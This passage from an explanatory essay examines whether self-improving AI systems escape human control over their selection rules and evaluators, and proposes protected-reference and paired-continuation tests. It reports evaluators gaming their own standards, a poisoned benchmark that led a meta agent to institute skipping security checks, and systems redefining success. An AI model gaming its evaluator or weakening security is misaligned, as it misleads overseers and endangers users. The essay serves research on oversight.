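### Who accepts a change of rule

According to the regress argument, editing the selection rules moves the human choice up a level, from which agents to keep to which rules to keep, but does not remove it. Suppose people write the first rule, and the system uses it to accept a second, then uses the second to accept a third, and so on. Each later rule is in force because the system accepted it under an earlier one, and people chose the first.

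The systems in the table fit this description. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators, but people wrote the replacement rule. When Hyperagents could edit parent selection, a language model chose the rule, but people had trained that model. People had also decided that a child only had to compile to enter the archive. A Gödel machine can replace its utility function, but the first replacement needs a proof in terms of the function its designers wrote.

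Zhou and colleagues conclude that something outside the system has to judge changes to the verifier, because a verifier that judged its own changes could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting better. *Hyperagents* argues for nearly the opposite, an improver that can rewrite itself, because otherwise each improver would need another to improve it. The two arguments are compatible. A program that rewrites itself avoids this regress, but people still wrote its first version.

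The regress argument shows where the rules came from, but that doesn't settle who controls them now. Suppose the founders of a club decide that a two-thirds vote can change any rule, including this one. Fifty years later, the members may have properly adopted rules that every founder would have hated. The argument would also imply that no adult is autonomous, since people's first values come from parents and teachers they didn't choose, and few would accept that conclusion. The regress therefore counts against a system's autonomy only if the first choice still constrains the later ones.

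### Whether the first choice fades

A Gödel machine's proofs have to account for later rewrites, so its first utility function should keep its influence however many there are.

A loop that only compares each new rule with the previous one gives weaker protection, because small differences can add up. Suppose each new evaluator reverses a random 5 percent of its predecessor's accept-or-reject decisions. After $n$ replacements, the expected agreement between the latest evaluator and the first is

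$$\frac{1+0.9^n}{2}$$

Agreement is 95 percent after one replacement, 67 percent after ten and 56 percent after twenty, approaching the 50 percent expected from coin flips. Real revisions aren't random, so they might drift faster than this or hardly at all.

An anchor limits the drift only on the cases it contains. If every evaluator has to be right on at least 90 percent of the anchor, any two must agree on at least 80 percent of it, even if a thousand replacements separate them. They could still disagree completely on cases outside the anchor.

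In experiments, some early choices have vanished quickly and others have lasted. Random parent selection disappeared within the first few turns of all five Hyperagents runs that could edit it. But Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno poisoned the benchmark of a Hyperagents system. Some tasks used self-signed certificates, which fail the usual check that a website is what it claims to be. The meta agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the check. Later agents inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark.

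The difference probably comes from what the later turns measured. Random selection was an obvious weakness in a search for higher scores, while skipping a security check may not have lowered scores on the clean benchmark. An early choice, whether made by the designers or an attacker, is likely to last if later tests don't measure its effects. The evidence also comes from short runs. The Hyperagents runs lasted about a hundred turns, and people controlled the scoring throughout.

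### Control over the search and control over the standard

A chemist who can run any experiment but cannot choose which disease to study has autonomy over methods but not goals. Srikanth and colleagues gave the research agents in AIDE² this kind of autonomy. The system could rewrite how the agents chose among their own solutions, but it could not change the private grade used to select the agents.

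An agent that can't edit the outer loop's selection rules could still use its own. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that tracks its remaining budget could run its own evolutionary search within a single turn of the outer loop.

A system can control its evaluator without controlling the standard the evaluator applies. The Red Queen Gödel Machine can find better ways to apply the standard that people set with the anchor, but it can't adopt a different standard.

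However, enough control over the search can make the standard irrelevant. Suppose the example archive of X, Y and Z keeps every working agent and picks parents with equal probability. The scores would then have no effect on which agents have descendants. The evaluator would be unchanged, but its results would matter only when someone picked the best agent at the end. A fixed evaluator therefore preserves human selection only if the search has to use its results.

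Control over the standard still matters more for autonomy from human selection, because the standard determines what the search is for. Such control also makes improvement harder to demonstrate, because a system that can redefine success may never fail by its own measure. Only an outside measurement can show whether it has improved.

### Scoring the same agents three ways

Pu and colleagues propose a test for a revised evaluator. Researchers freeze a set of agents and score each one with the old evaluator, the new evaluator and a protected reference, an independent measurement that the system can't influence. Because the agents don't change, any difference in their scores beyond ordinary noise comes from the evaluators. Comparing the scores with the reference shows whether the new evaluator corrects the old one's decisions.

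The scores in this example are invented. A loop accepts agents that score at least 0.50, and it is considering two revisions of its evaluator:

| Frozen agent | Protected reference | Old evaluator | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
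| Average | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Agents accepted | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Decisions matching the reference | | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Both revisions raise the average score, although no agent has changed. The first revision passes because it reverses the decisions on agents 2 and 3, and both new decisions match the reference. The second fails because it reverses the decisions on agents 4 and 5, and both new decisions contradict the reference. Someone who saw only the average would prefer the second revision. A real test would need many more agents, since five matching decisions could easily be luck.

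The reference also has to stay secret. If the system learns from the results, it can start to fit its evaluators to the reference, and researchers then need fresh evidence for the final report. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* recommends tracking changes to evaluators as part of the system's history. Without this record, nobody can tell which scores are comparable.

This test can't settle every dispute about autonomy, because people usually choose the reference. If a system found a better standard than its designers', its new evaluator would fail the test because its judgments would differ from their labels. Objective outcomes reduce this problem where they exist. For example, if an evaluator rejects a patch that the reference accepts, and the patch later crashes in use, the evaluator was right. But there may never be such an outcome for the quality of a scientific paper.

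### Running the old and new procedures side by side

A good evaluator might still guide the search badly, and a new rule for parent selection produces no scores to check. To test such changes, Pu and colleagues propose *paired continuations*. Researchers make two copies of the system, with the same agents, learning rules and stored memory. One copy continues with the old improvement procedure and the other with the new one. Neither copy can revise its procedure further, and both get the same tasks, permissions and budget. Researchers then test the resulting agents on the same protected tasks.

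Suppose they do this with the two revised evaluators. Each continuation starts from an agent that scores 0.40 on the protected tasks and lasts for 20 turns. These invented figures are averages over ten repetitions:

| Evaluator during the continuation | Final score by that evaluator | Final score on protected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| First revision | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Second revision | 0.81 | 0.43 |

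The first revision passes again, because its agents end up 0.07 ahead of those from the old procedure. The second fails because its agents reach only 0.43, and the old procedure would have taken them to 0.46. A before-and-after comparison would have counted the second revision as a success, since its agents started at 0.40.

Whether the revision justified the computing it took is a separate question. Suppose that each continuation runs for 20 turns, and that finding and checking the first revision used as much computing as 60 turns. If the system uses the revision for only one continuation, the fair comparison is with 80 turns of the old procedure. If it uses the revision for six continuations, each one's share of the 60 turns is 10, so the fair comparison is with 30 turns.

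Few researchers have run such tests. Pu and colleagues cite a review by Chen and colleagues of 114 studies, 26 of which claimed to improve an improvement procedure. Only four of those compared earlier and later improvers from the same starting points with matched budgets. Zhou and colleagues require much the same comparison before they call a robot's self-improvement recursive, and they find that no surveyed system meets their full definition.

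Hyperagents compared editable meta agents with a frozen one and showed that a meta agent developed on two tasks could produce better agents for a third. Evo² compared a trained improver with an untrained one, using the same starting agents and search procedure, although its cost figures left out the training. Both are evidence that a system can get better at writing changes, but neither tested a system that had rewritten its evaluation standard. The Red Queen experiments did change the evaluator, but they compared whole runs, so the differences could have come from luck or from edits unrelated to the evaluator.

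A variation on paired continuations could measure whether the designers' first choice of selection rule loses its influence. Researchers would start several copies of a system with different selection rules and let each copy edit its own. If the copies ended up with similar rules and similar agents, the starting rule would have lost most of its influence. The Hyperagents runs hint at this, since all five replaced random selection with some version of UCB, but they all started from the same rule and used the same language model. Copies built on different models would help show whether the system had moved away from human choices or had only replaced its designers' rule with a textbook one.
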